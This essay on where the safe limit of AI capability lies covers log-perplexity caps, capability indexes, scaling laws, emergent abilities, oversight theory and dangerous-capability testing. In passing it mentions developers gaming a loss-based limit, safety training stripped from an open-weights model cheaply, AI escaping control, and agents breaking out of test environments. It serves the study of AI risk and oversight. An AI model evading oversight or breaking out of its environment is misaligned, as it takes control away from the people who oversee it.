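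A developer can read log-perplexity throughout a training run, since training works by lowering it, and can stop the run at a chosen value. Unlike compute, log-perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, because a better algorithm lowers it further with the same number of operations. An employee of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, made this point in a personal capacity in a comment collected by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI. The commenter wasn't sure that perplexity is the right measure for pacing AI, but thought it much better than compute alone.

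Pachocki lists four weaknesses himself, the first being that it is hard to compare models from different developers. Log-perplexity is an average per token, and developers divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a 100-byte passage equally well, each with a total error of 20 nats, the one that splits the passage into 25 tokens scores 0.80 and the one that splits it into 20 scores 1.00. Dividing by the length of the text instead gives both models the same score, 0.20 nats (0.29 bits) per byte.

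Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's test text, with permission, and dividing it the same way. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, which Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, said was roughly similar to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He called the access a special case and suggested using bits per byte and other test texts for comparisons across the industry. Mowshowitz would at first accept figures that can only be compared between one company's models, because they already show how fast that company is progressing.

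Which model ranks as more advanced also depends on the text used in the test. OpenAI's test is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (2026), but a model can improve on code without improving equally on biology. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 546 separate domains of text because a single score on mixed data hides such differences. For example, Magic's smaller run predicted computer science papers better than DeepSeek V4 Pro did (0.425 bits per byte against 0.437) but predicted mathematics papers worse (0.367 against 0.354).

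A limit would make this worse by giving developers a reason to make the loss look high, when until now they have tried to lower it. A developer would gain from a model that predicted the test text badly but did everything else well, and could try to produce one by, for example, leaving code similar to the test text out of the training data.

Another weakness Pachocki names is that log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. PYMNTS reports a related objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. A model that predicts human writing well will also predict the mistakes in that writing. Mowshowitz adds that the mathematical breakthroughs may have coincided with the lower loss without resulting from it, since nearly everything about these models improves over time.

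The minimum possible loss is also unknown. Some of any text is unpredictable in principle, so the loss can't reach zero, and Pachocki expects small reductions to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the minimum. Where the minimum lies therefore affects how far away the next window is. For illustration, if the minimum were 0.50, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove about a quarter of the avoidable error. If it were 0.65, the same step would remove more than half. A margin of 0.02 below an agreed limit could therefore be generous in the first case and thin in the second.

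The most serious weakness is that a model's abilities can grow a great deal while its loss stays the same. Written reasoning makes a model much more capable but, as Pachocki acknowledges, doesn't reduce its perplexity at all. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. That progress was large. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2 was the first model to perform at or above the level of human experts on well-specified professional tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 17.6 percent for the version released four weeks earlier.

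Part of the flat stretch may be an artefact. After GPT-4, OpenAI switched to a scheme for dividing text that has about twice as many possible tokens. If that scheme splits code into fewer tokens, it raises the error per token, and the later models would look worse than they were. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the way OpenAI measured the loss produced the shape of the graph. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he says OpenAI admits that the held-out text is small.

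Magic's comparison shows the same gap among models of similar age. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra predicts code and research papers about as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it predicts worked solutions to mathematics problems better. After post-training, Nemotron solved 27 percent of a set of hard competition problems, while DeepSeek solved 65 percent.

Pachocki could reply that the abilities were latent in GPT-4's pretraining and that OpenAI took three years to draw them out. If so, log-perplexity measures what a model might become once people learn to use it fully. Limiting it would then be reasonable, but the limit would have to allow for methods that nobody has invented yet. In 2023 a tester could have correctly judged a model at 0.91 to be harmless, and two years later a developer could have turned a similar base model into something like GPT-5.2. An upper edge measured in log-perplexity moves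 whenever post-training improves, just as one measured in compute moves whenever pretraining improves.

### Capability indexes and length of task

A composite index avoids this by testing the finished model. It combines scores from many tests into one number, and an outside organisation can calculate it for every developer's models. In July 2026 the evaluation company Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 on its Intelligence Index, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* (2026).

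An average score hides differences between skills. A model that scores 90 in history and 10 in hacking has the same mean as one that scores 50 in both, but only the hacking score bears on an attack on a power grid. On the same company's index of coding agents, Sol scored 80 and Fable 77, reversing their order, though each ran inside its own developer's software, which affects the result. The people who maintain an index also have to replace tests that models have mastered, so a score of 60 may not mean the same thing two years later. And a developer can't choose a model's score in advance, as it can choose an amount of compute, but has to train the model and then measure it. Testing partway through training helps, but a half-trained model hasn't yet had the post-training that would bring out its abilities.

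METR measures the length of task that a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This is closer to the hazard than an average of exam scores, because escaping control or carrying out AI research would take a long series of steps without a fatal mistake. Human working time is also a unit that has meaning outside the test. But a model might manage day-long programming tasks and fail at hour-long ones in a laboratory. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for reliable work, and where a single success would be harmful, a model could be dangerous even if it succeeds less often than that. METR's tasks are also now too short to measure the strongest models reliably.

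As with an index, a developer learns what length of task a model can complete after training it. An operator can limit how long an agent runs between human checks, but task length is measured by how long a person would take. A model may finish in twenty minutes what takes a person two days, so limiting its running time to an hour doesn't restrict it to tasks that would take a person an hour.

### A region in several dimensions

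If no single number is good enough, the band could be a region in several dimensions. Engineers already describe machines this way when they can fail in more than one manner. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a design for laboratories in which an AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, gives the usual mathematics. Let x stand for the state of the whole laboratory, including its temperatures, pressures, chemicals and the positions of its robots. Engineers choose a function h that is negative in every dangerous state and positive in safe ones. The safe set is

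S = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}

and its edge is where h(x) = 0. For the upper edge of Fermi's pile, x is just k, and h(k) = 1.0065 − k. At k = 1.0006 the value of h was 0.0059, which was the margin.

When there are several hazards, each has its own h, and a state is safe only if every h is at least zero. A vessel that must stay below 200 degrees and 5 bar has h₁ = 200 − temperature and h₂ = 5 − pressure. At 120 degrees and 6 bar it is unsafe, and cooling it further helps only if that lowers the pressure. A composite index would instead let a wide margin on one hazard offset a breach on another.

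Being inside the limits at this moment isn't enough. If the vessel is at 195 degrees and warming by ten degrees a minute, and the cooling takes a minute to work, the vessel will pass 200 whatever anyone does. *Safe-SDL* therefore defines a safety envelope, the set of states from which the system can be sure of staying within its limits. One way to stay inside is to restrict how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

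With γ set at 0.1 per minute, the vessel may warm by up to 5 degrees a minute at 150 degrees, by 1 degree a minute at 190, and not at all at 200. If the AI's request would warm the vessel faster than that, a separate controller changes the request just enough to satisfy the rule, so the laboratory's safety doesn't depend on the AI planning well.

This is practical in a laboratory because engineers know how fast a heater warms a vessel and can read the temperature continuously. But for a frontier model, nobody has an h for a capability such as taking over computer networks, or an equation for how that capability changes during training. The notation only clarifies what a developer would have to know.

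Developers can more easily borrow the practice of claiming safety only under stated conditions. Makers of self-driving cars specify an operational design domain, the roads, weather and speeds the car is designed for. Developers can specify similar conditions for an AI system in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes constraint-based claims among the types a safety case can contain. For example, a developer might claim that a model is acceptably safe for vetted users when it has no internet access and a monitor checks every action. Evidence for that claim doesn't establish that the same model is acceptably safe with a web browser.

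A cruder scheme from the Future of Life Institute (2025) sorts systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality or intelligence. Systems weak in all three would face no requirements, and those strong in any one would go in the next tier up. The scheme is easy to apply once "strong" is defined, but defining it is the same problem as finding the edge of the band.

In August 2026 the SAFE AI Foundation proposed a safe operating limit with five dimensions: capability, behaviour, society, governance and ethics. Toh and Jain, in a preprint from the foundation that has not been peer reviewed, call it the SAFE AI Operating Point and define it as an upper bound on capability and autonomy beyond which people could no longer keep effective control. So far, the proposal deserves little weight as a way to locate the band. Governance surely affects how safe an AI system is, but without a scale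 for it nobody can tell whether a change in governance has brought a system nearer to the edge of the band. Toh and Jain's formula for the limit also reduces the five dimensions to one maximum capability, C_max, and they give no value for it.

Their own addition is more useful. They treat the breadth of access to a system as a separate variable, X, which runs from 0 (nobody may use it) to 1 (anyone may download it anonymously). A system is in the safe region if

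C ≤ C_max and X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

where B, the widest access permitted, shrinks as capability C, autonomy A and the stakes of the field D rise, and grows with S, an indicator of the system's intended use and demonstrated safety. They grade autonomy in five levels, from a system that only answers prompts to one that can acquire resources, start further agents or change how it runs. They say that their curves are illustrations, and someone would still have to measure B. But a developer or regulator can set access directly, which makes it one of the few quantities in this debate that behaves like a control rod.

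### The band belongs to the whole system

In Fermi's reactor, k depended on the whole pile, not just the uranium, and a neutron counter responded to the whole pile too. Log-perplexity is more like a test of the uranium's purity, because it measures only the model and not what people build with it.

The danger from an AI system depends on the model and also on its tools, who can use it, how many copies are running and how strong outside defences are. Suppose, using invented scores, that a catastrophe becomes possible when the model's ability plus its tools minus the world's defences reaches 10. A model with an ability of 8, tools of 1 and defences of 0 totals 9, just inside the band. If the operator connects it to more software and its tools rise to 3, the total becomes 11. If other people then fix the flaws it could exploit, raising defences to 2, the total returns to 9. The model's ability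 stayed at 8 throughout, but the ability at which a catastrophe becomes possible fell from 9 to 7 and then rose back to 9.

The number of copies matters because their work adds up. Ten thousand equally capable copies of a model searching for software flaws do as much work in a day as one copy does in about 27 years. Changes in defences can move the edge in either direction. Carlsmith hopes to raise it by having AI systems repair the world's software, and it would fall if, for example, a new laboratory service let anyone order dangerous biological material without a check.

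Further training can also make a test result no longer apply. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model released for download in 2023, for under $200 of computing. A test of the original model is therefore weak evidence about the versions other people make from it. Toh and Jain distinguish between models whose weights have been published and those whose weights have not. A company that serves a model from its own computers can monitor how people use it, limit the rate of use, withdraw access or shut it down. Once the weights are published, the company can do none of this to the copies, so it can no longer set access, tools or the number of copies.

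Lee and colleagues point out that when a business builds on someone else's model, the supplier may update it without notice, which undermines any safety case that treated the model as fixed. The business may then be running a system that nobody has assessed, even if it has changed nothing in its own tools, access or monitoring.

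## Predicting the upper edge from theory

Fermi's team knew that a reactor has an upper edge, and roughly where it lies, because they had a theory of the chain reaction. Researchers have a partial theory of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. It predicts well how far a model's log-perplexity will fall as the developer adds computation and data, but it doesn't predict what the model will be able to do. This is like being able to calculate k for a pile of any size without knowing that the pile's behavior changes when k reaches 1 or 1.0065.

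*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a fuller theory is emerging, a "learning mechanics" that would predict training results from first principles. For now, researchers mostly forecast by fitting curves to past training runs.

### What scaling laws predict

To get a scaling law, researchers train many small models, fit a formula to their losses, and use it to predict the loss of a larger model. The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models for a paper of 2022:

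L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the log-perplexity, and N and D are again the numbers of weights and training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. The second term is the extra error from having a finite network, and the third is the extra error from having finite data. Both shrink more and more slowly as N and D grow.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted the formula again. They recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots on a published chart, and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The runs behind the formula had up to about 16 billion weights and 500 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues then built a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the figures that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives.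 For Chinchilla the refitted formula predicts

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

A model with ten times the weights and ten times the tokens would need a hundred times the compute, and the formula predicts

L = 1.8172 + 0.0366 + 0.0324 = 1.886

(OpenAI's published losses come from a different text, so they can't be compared with these.)

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues had originally found give different answers:

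| Constants | Floor (E) | Chinchilla | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 1.921 | 1.806 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 1.974 | 1.886 |

At a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the two predictions differ by 0.08, almost as much as the whole improvement that the refitted formula predicts. They differ because Hoffmann and colleagues mistakenly averaged the errors over their runs instead of adding them up, which made their fitting program stop too early. The mistake also made their error bars so narrow that, as Besiroglu and colleagues calculated, they would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them. It stood for two years in one of the field's most influential papers, but did little damage because Hoffmann and colleagues had also used two other methods. They built Chinchilla using the ratio those methods gave, about 20 tokens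 of data for each weight, rather than the 70 or so implied by the faulty fit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed the 20-token ratio.

Developers can predict a model's final loss accurately by fitting the law to their own smaller runs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company did this for GPT-4 shortly after the run began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Marin, an open project that trains language models, describes a stricter test in *About Delphi*. It forecast the final loss of a model with 25 billion weights using 300 times less compute than that model's run, registered the forecast in advance, and came within 0.2 percent of the actual loss.

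The formula works less well at the extremes. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that it treats network size and data as independent when they aren't, since extra data helps a large network more than a small one. A scaling law also holds for only one training method, and a better method changes the constants. Pachocki thinks AI systems could produce an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and says they have already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's newest models. If they do, anyone extrapolating from old runs would overestimate the next model's loss and so underestimate how advanced it will be.

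### What they leave out

The formula has no term for abilities. Pachocki admits that it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which loss, and says OpenAI may not currently be testing for the ones that will appear next. Yudkowsky's comment on OpenAI's graph, which Mowshowitz reprints, was harsher: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

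As far as anyone has shown, that is true of the abilities that mattered most, such as research mathematics. It's too sweeping if it means that nobody has ever forecast an ability. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of how often it would pass HumanEval, a test of writing short computer programs, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The company assumed that

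−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is compute and α and k are constants to fit. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the group that OpenAI plotted and nearly as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

This method only works if small models sometimes succeed, because it extends a trend in success rates, such as from one in a thousand attempts for a small model to one in a hundred for a larger one. OpenAI therefore restricted it to problems that every model could solve at least once, given enough attempts. Many of the abilities people worry about have never appeared in small models.

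### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, many researchers thought that such forecasts were impossible for some abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models' performance.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps were a "mirage" created by how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model must get all twenty steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 80 percent of the time, it finishes the task about 1 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step it succeeds 12 percent of the time, at 95 percent 36 percent, and at 99 percent 82 percent. Accuracy on each step improves smoothly while the score for the whole task rises sharply, so a researcher who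 measured single steps would have predicted the rise.

This is encouraging for forecasters, but the jump can still do harm. Breaking into a computer network also takes many steps, and the victim cares whether the whole attack works. Developers therefore need to measure performance on each step, which they can do only after identifying the steps.

Some jumps also persist under smoother scoring. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers. Chance also affects whether a model gains an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes an experiment in which many copies of the same model, differing only in their random starting points, were trained to add numbers and then tested on longer numbers than they had seen. At many sizes, the copies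 split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar effect during training. In models of 14 to 410 million weights, with ten random starts for each size, performance on a task rose suddenly when a model learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to for that task.

If dangerous abilities behave this way, even a perfect theory would give only the probability that a model with a given loss has a particular ability. A developer might find one model harmless, then train another to the same loss by the same method and get a harmful one. These experiments used small networks and simple tasks, and nobody knows how much the random starting point matters in frontier models.

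### How often the trend can be extended

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how often a model's performance follows its loss predictably. They went back to 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used in 2024 to argue that it does. In the best case, performance follows a curve such as

y = a × exp(c × x) + b

where x is the loss on some test text and a, b and c are constants. Lourie and colleagues found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent. On the other 28, performance got worse as the loss fell, rose and fell again, jumped suddenly, followed no trend, or was too noisy to extrapolate.

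The choice of test text could also reverse a result. On one set of questions about short passages, models trained on the text collection RedPajama improved faster than models trained on another collection, C4, when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models improved faster. Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On three of them, the shape of the trend differed between the groups, apparently because of details such as the number of answer choices.

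The 39 percent comes from small models, with at most 6.9 billion weights, so it isn't the chance that a forecast about a frontier model will succeed. A task can look trendless just because every model tested is too weak for it. On one reading test, one group's models showed no visible trend, while another group's, which covered a wider range of losses, showed a clear one. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may fix some of this. But someone forecasting a dangerous ability would often have only models too weak to show a trend.

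Two models can have the same loss on the right answer to a multiple-choice question and still choose different answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30 percent. If the other 70 percent is split evenly among three wrong answers, the model picks the right one. If one wrong answer gets 40 percent, the model picks that one, although the loss on the right answer is the same. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces much of the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to this effect. A forecast of these scores therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

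*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they trained on the same data, even if they differ in size, design and how they divide text. This supports using Pachocki's measure, log-perplexity, to compare a developer's own models, as long as the developer doesn't change the data. But the finding isn't enough to predict what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has reached.

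### Forecasts made in 2026

The largest recent attempt, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), starts from compute. It covers about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, most of them post-trained. For each of six tests, it estimates the 98th-percentile score among models with a given amount of pretraining compute. The estimate follows an S-shaped curve that rises with compute and then levels off. At 10²⁴ operations, it was 83 percent on an instruction-following test and 54 percent on hard mathematics problems.

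Zhang and colleagues then fitted the curve to the models of one period and checked it against those of the next. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models under the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent. On hard mathematics, newer models kept scoring above it. These forecasts suggest that for some skills compute limits what post-training can bring out. But they covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had already used, and a search for the upper edge needs predictions for larger amounts. The curve was also only moderately better than assuming that compute makes no difference, with an average error of 2.2 percentage points against 3.6. Mathematical reasoning, where the curve did not hold, is also closer to what a dangerous system would need than most of the other skills tested.

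Another approach looks for an early sign inside the network. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studies a simple ability called induction, which means noticing that a phrase has appeared before and repeating what followed it. Just before a model learns this, one of its components starts attending to the previous token. In five sets of published models, an alarm based on this component always went off before the ability appeared, and in four of the five it went off earlier than the best possible alarm based on loss. The researchers had registered a prediction about the size of these leads, but it was wrong because the component gave more warning than they expected and the loss was also a better guide than they expected. They also had to replace their definition of when the ability had appeared, because one odd reading late in training made the original one fail.

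This is the closest AI equivalent of Fermi's neutron counter. But researchers already understood how induction works inside a neural network and knew which component to watch. Nobody has found a comparable component for breaking into computer networks or designing pathogens, and those abilities may depend on many components that develop at different times.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes training a second neural network to predict performance, instead of using a simple formula. The network takes the separate token losses as input, because averaging the loss over a whole text hides changes in individual tokens. Such a forecast could be useful for planning, but a developer would have little reason to trust it beyond the range of the network's training examples, because nobody would understand why it worked.

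### Proving that a system stays inside

The methods so far try to forecast what a model can do. A research programme called guaranteed safe AI instead aims to prove limits on what a system will do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines the approach by three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. Together they produce a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome.

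The heated laboratory vessel described earlier would suit this method. The equation for how fast the vessel warms would be the world model, and the 200-degree limit would be the specification. The verifier would prove that no command the AI can send heats the vessel past that limit, which would give a true upper edge.

Predicting the upper edge is much harder for an AI agent with internet access. The world model would have to cover all the relevant effects the agent could have, which depend on how people respond to its messages and on flaws in software that nobody has inspected. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows a world model to be incomplete, as long as it errs on the side of caution where it can. That works when someone knows which assumptions are cautious. An engineer can assume that a heater is more powerful than it is, but it isn't clear what the equivalent assumption would be about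 a person reading an email.

The specification is also a problem, because nobody knows how to write "safe to use" as a mathematical statement. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the same objection to an AI that only outputs proofs. The programme can still guarantee narrower properties, and a set of these guarantees might be very useful. But a proof that an agent never sends data to an unapproved address doesn't rule out harm through an approved one.

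In 2026 the general version was still a goal. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a vision of agents that learn world models a verifier can analyse, and points to early results, such as learned models with a measurable error. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions aren't enough to make a world model safe to rely on, because a mistake in what the system observes, remembers or carries out can still lead to an unsafe decision, and can persist when the system updates itself. The programme looks most promising for closed settings with good physical models, but it still seems far from locating an edge for a general agent.

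A different theory concerns how much stronger an AI can be than its supervisor. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models supervision as a game between players of unequal ability, and fits curves to how each side's skill in the game depends on its general capability. In this model the supervisor succeeds less often as the capability gap grows, so the largest acceptable gap would be a kind of upper edge.

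### Two calculations from nuclear physics

Even if researchers developed a theory to predict the point up to which a model is safe, its prediction could be wrong. Nuclear physicists have twice made calculations of this kind with a great deal at stake, and only one was right.

During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. Fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone. His colleagues had ruled this out to their satisfaction before the first test in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602.

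They compared the energy that fusion would add to very hot air with the energy the air would lose through radiation from its electrons. For the reaction to spread, the gain has to exceed the loss. Where they were unsure, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that every sufficiently energetic collision between nitrogen nuclei would cause fusion, and later measurements put the true rate at less than half of that. Even so, the loss was always at least 1.6 times the gain. A bomb would also have had to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to billions of degrees, but its own centre reached only millions. They still ended the report by acknowledging a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way and calling for more work. The conclusion has held in every test since, including tests of far larger bombs.

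On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew lithium-6 would produce tritium, which fuses readily, but they treated lithium-7 as inert. The fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 too, which made more tritium and a much bigger explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

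Expert physicists made both predictions using much the same science, but only the 1946 calculation covered the worst plausible case. It tested whether that case could start a runaway reaction, so a moderate mistake would have used up some of the margin without changing the answer. The designers of Castle Bravo estimated the most likely yield, with no allowance for a reaction they had left out. A scaling law likewise predicts the most likely loss, and nobody knows how to calculate the worst set of abilities that a model with that loss could have.

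### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for how far to trust a calculation that says a catastrophe is very unlikely. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the risk if its own argument is right. Suppose that a report puts this at one in a billion, that there's a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and that the risk is 1 percent if there is one. The total is

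P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would make no noticeable difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) has a real case. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had analysed whether the Large Hadron Collider could make a dangerous black hole, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. With a number that small, practically the only risk left is that the analysis is wrong.

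One chance in 1,000 of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They sort possible flaws into three kinds. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The theory may be right but the model may leave something out, which is how they classify Castle Bravo. Or someone may miscalculate, as NASA's contractor did with the units for a Mars probe lost in 1999, and as Hoffmann and colleagues did with their scaling law.

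The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. One analysis found that a collider at Brookhaven had a yearly chance of less than two in a billion of producing a form of matter that would consume the Earth. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. The analysis relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions, but if the Earth hadn't survived, nobody would be here to notice. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so the flaw was harmless, but the people running the collider hadn't known that.

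An unknown flaw in a middling risk estimate could just as easily mean that the real risk is lower as that it is higher. But when the estimate is one in a billion, the real risk can't be much lower and could be much higher. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They say there's no plausible way for a pencil to do it, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal. Advanced AI is different, because people have described plausible ways for it to cause a catastrophe.

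The weak point of the formula is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows what value to give it, and anyone can get an alarming or a comforting answer by choosing the value to suit. The formula still shows how much a safety claim depends on that guess.

For AI, the chance of a flaw in the theory would be far higher than one in 1,000, because the theory is young and has had few tests. If a theory put the risk below some level of log-perplexity at one in a billion, but had a 10 percent chance of being seriously wrong and a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in that case, the total risk would be about one in 1,000. To bring the total down to one in a million, with the same 1 percent risk if the theory is wrong, people would have to be 99.99 percent sure of the theory. Nobody is that confident in any claim about which abilities appear at which loss.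 Allowing for error in the theory matters much less to someone who already puts the risk at 5 or 10 percent, since a small chance of error barely changes such an estimate.

A second argument helps a great deal if it's independent of the first. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the worked example above, the total risk would fall from one in 100,000 to about one in 90 million. The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider combined arguments in this way, arguing that black holes would evaporate, that they would lose their charge only if they also evaporated, and that stable ones dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed certain stars. Arguments about AI can look more independent than they are. For example, a forecast from scaling laws and a set of test results would both be wrong if post-training later brought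 out abilities that nobody had seen in any model.

Ord and colleagues also suggest checking whether a theory correctly predicts smaller, more frequent accidents. For AI, a theory might predict how often agents of a given ability break out of a test environment. Developers could count these breakouts well before a catastrophe.

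## Testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities

No theory predicts which abilities a model will have, so developers test for them after training. They name a harm, work out which ability would make it possible, build a test of that ability, try to bring out the model's best performance, and compare the score with a threshold. Each step can introduce errors, which limit how accurately anyone can place a model relative to the upper edge of the band.

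### From a harm to a threshold

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, works through these steps for six abilities in weapons development, cybersecurity, persuasion and AI research. He looks for harms that cheap precautions couldn't prevent and that have a substantial chance of costing society more than $10 billion, or a smaller but real chance of costing more than $100 billion. One is a chemical or biological attack by a non-expert. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and very few of them would want to. More people could make one if a model could match a human expert at advising someone with a college education and a moderate amount of time and money.

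The AI company Anthropic has a threshold for much the same harm. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets it at the point where a model can "significantly assist" people who have only a basic scientific or technical education to get, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody can score "significantly", so the company uses a collection of narrower tests and sets a level of concern for each. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report that came out with the model in May 2025, Anthropic gives these levels and scores, among others:

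| Test | Level of concern | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 33 questions on biological weapons | at least as good as experts on 27 | better than experts on 17 |
| Virology questions with images | expert average of 22.1% | above it |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory biology | human level on all four | human level on three |
| 42 software problems that take a person over an hour | more than 50% solved | 40% solved |
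| Removing near-duplicate lines from a file | success in 20% of attempts | success in 33% |

The first three tests concern weapons, and the other two concern AI that could do AI research by itself. Opus 4 reached the level of concern on two of the five, but Anthropic concluded that those two tests had become too easy, not that the model was dangerous. This is reasonable for any single test, because a model must be able to answer questions about viruses to guide a novice through producing one, but may still be a poor guide even if it can answer them. But a developer that retires every test its model passes, without replacing those tests with harder ones, will never find a model dangerous.

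### Why a failed test shows less than a passed one

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, unless the model cheated or had memorized the answer. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may not have managed to bring it out.

Testers work hard to get a model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. They often use a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, because a refusal would look like inability. They add worked examples and software tools, study the failures, and rewrite their instructions. Even so, on one of Anthropic's virology tests, the finished Claude models did better than the unrestricted versions, which the company had tested to see the models at their most capable.

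Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. A model that succeeds at a task 5 percent of the time has a 79 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 30 independent attempts. On a set of questions about unusual biology, Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average, but 0.81 when Anthropic counted only its best answer out of 30. Anthropic treated the average as the fairer measure because an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. That makes sense in biology, where checking an answer may take weeks of laboratory work. In cybersecurity, an attacker can run each program to see whether it works, so the best of 30 is closer to what the attacker would get.

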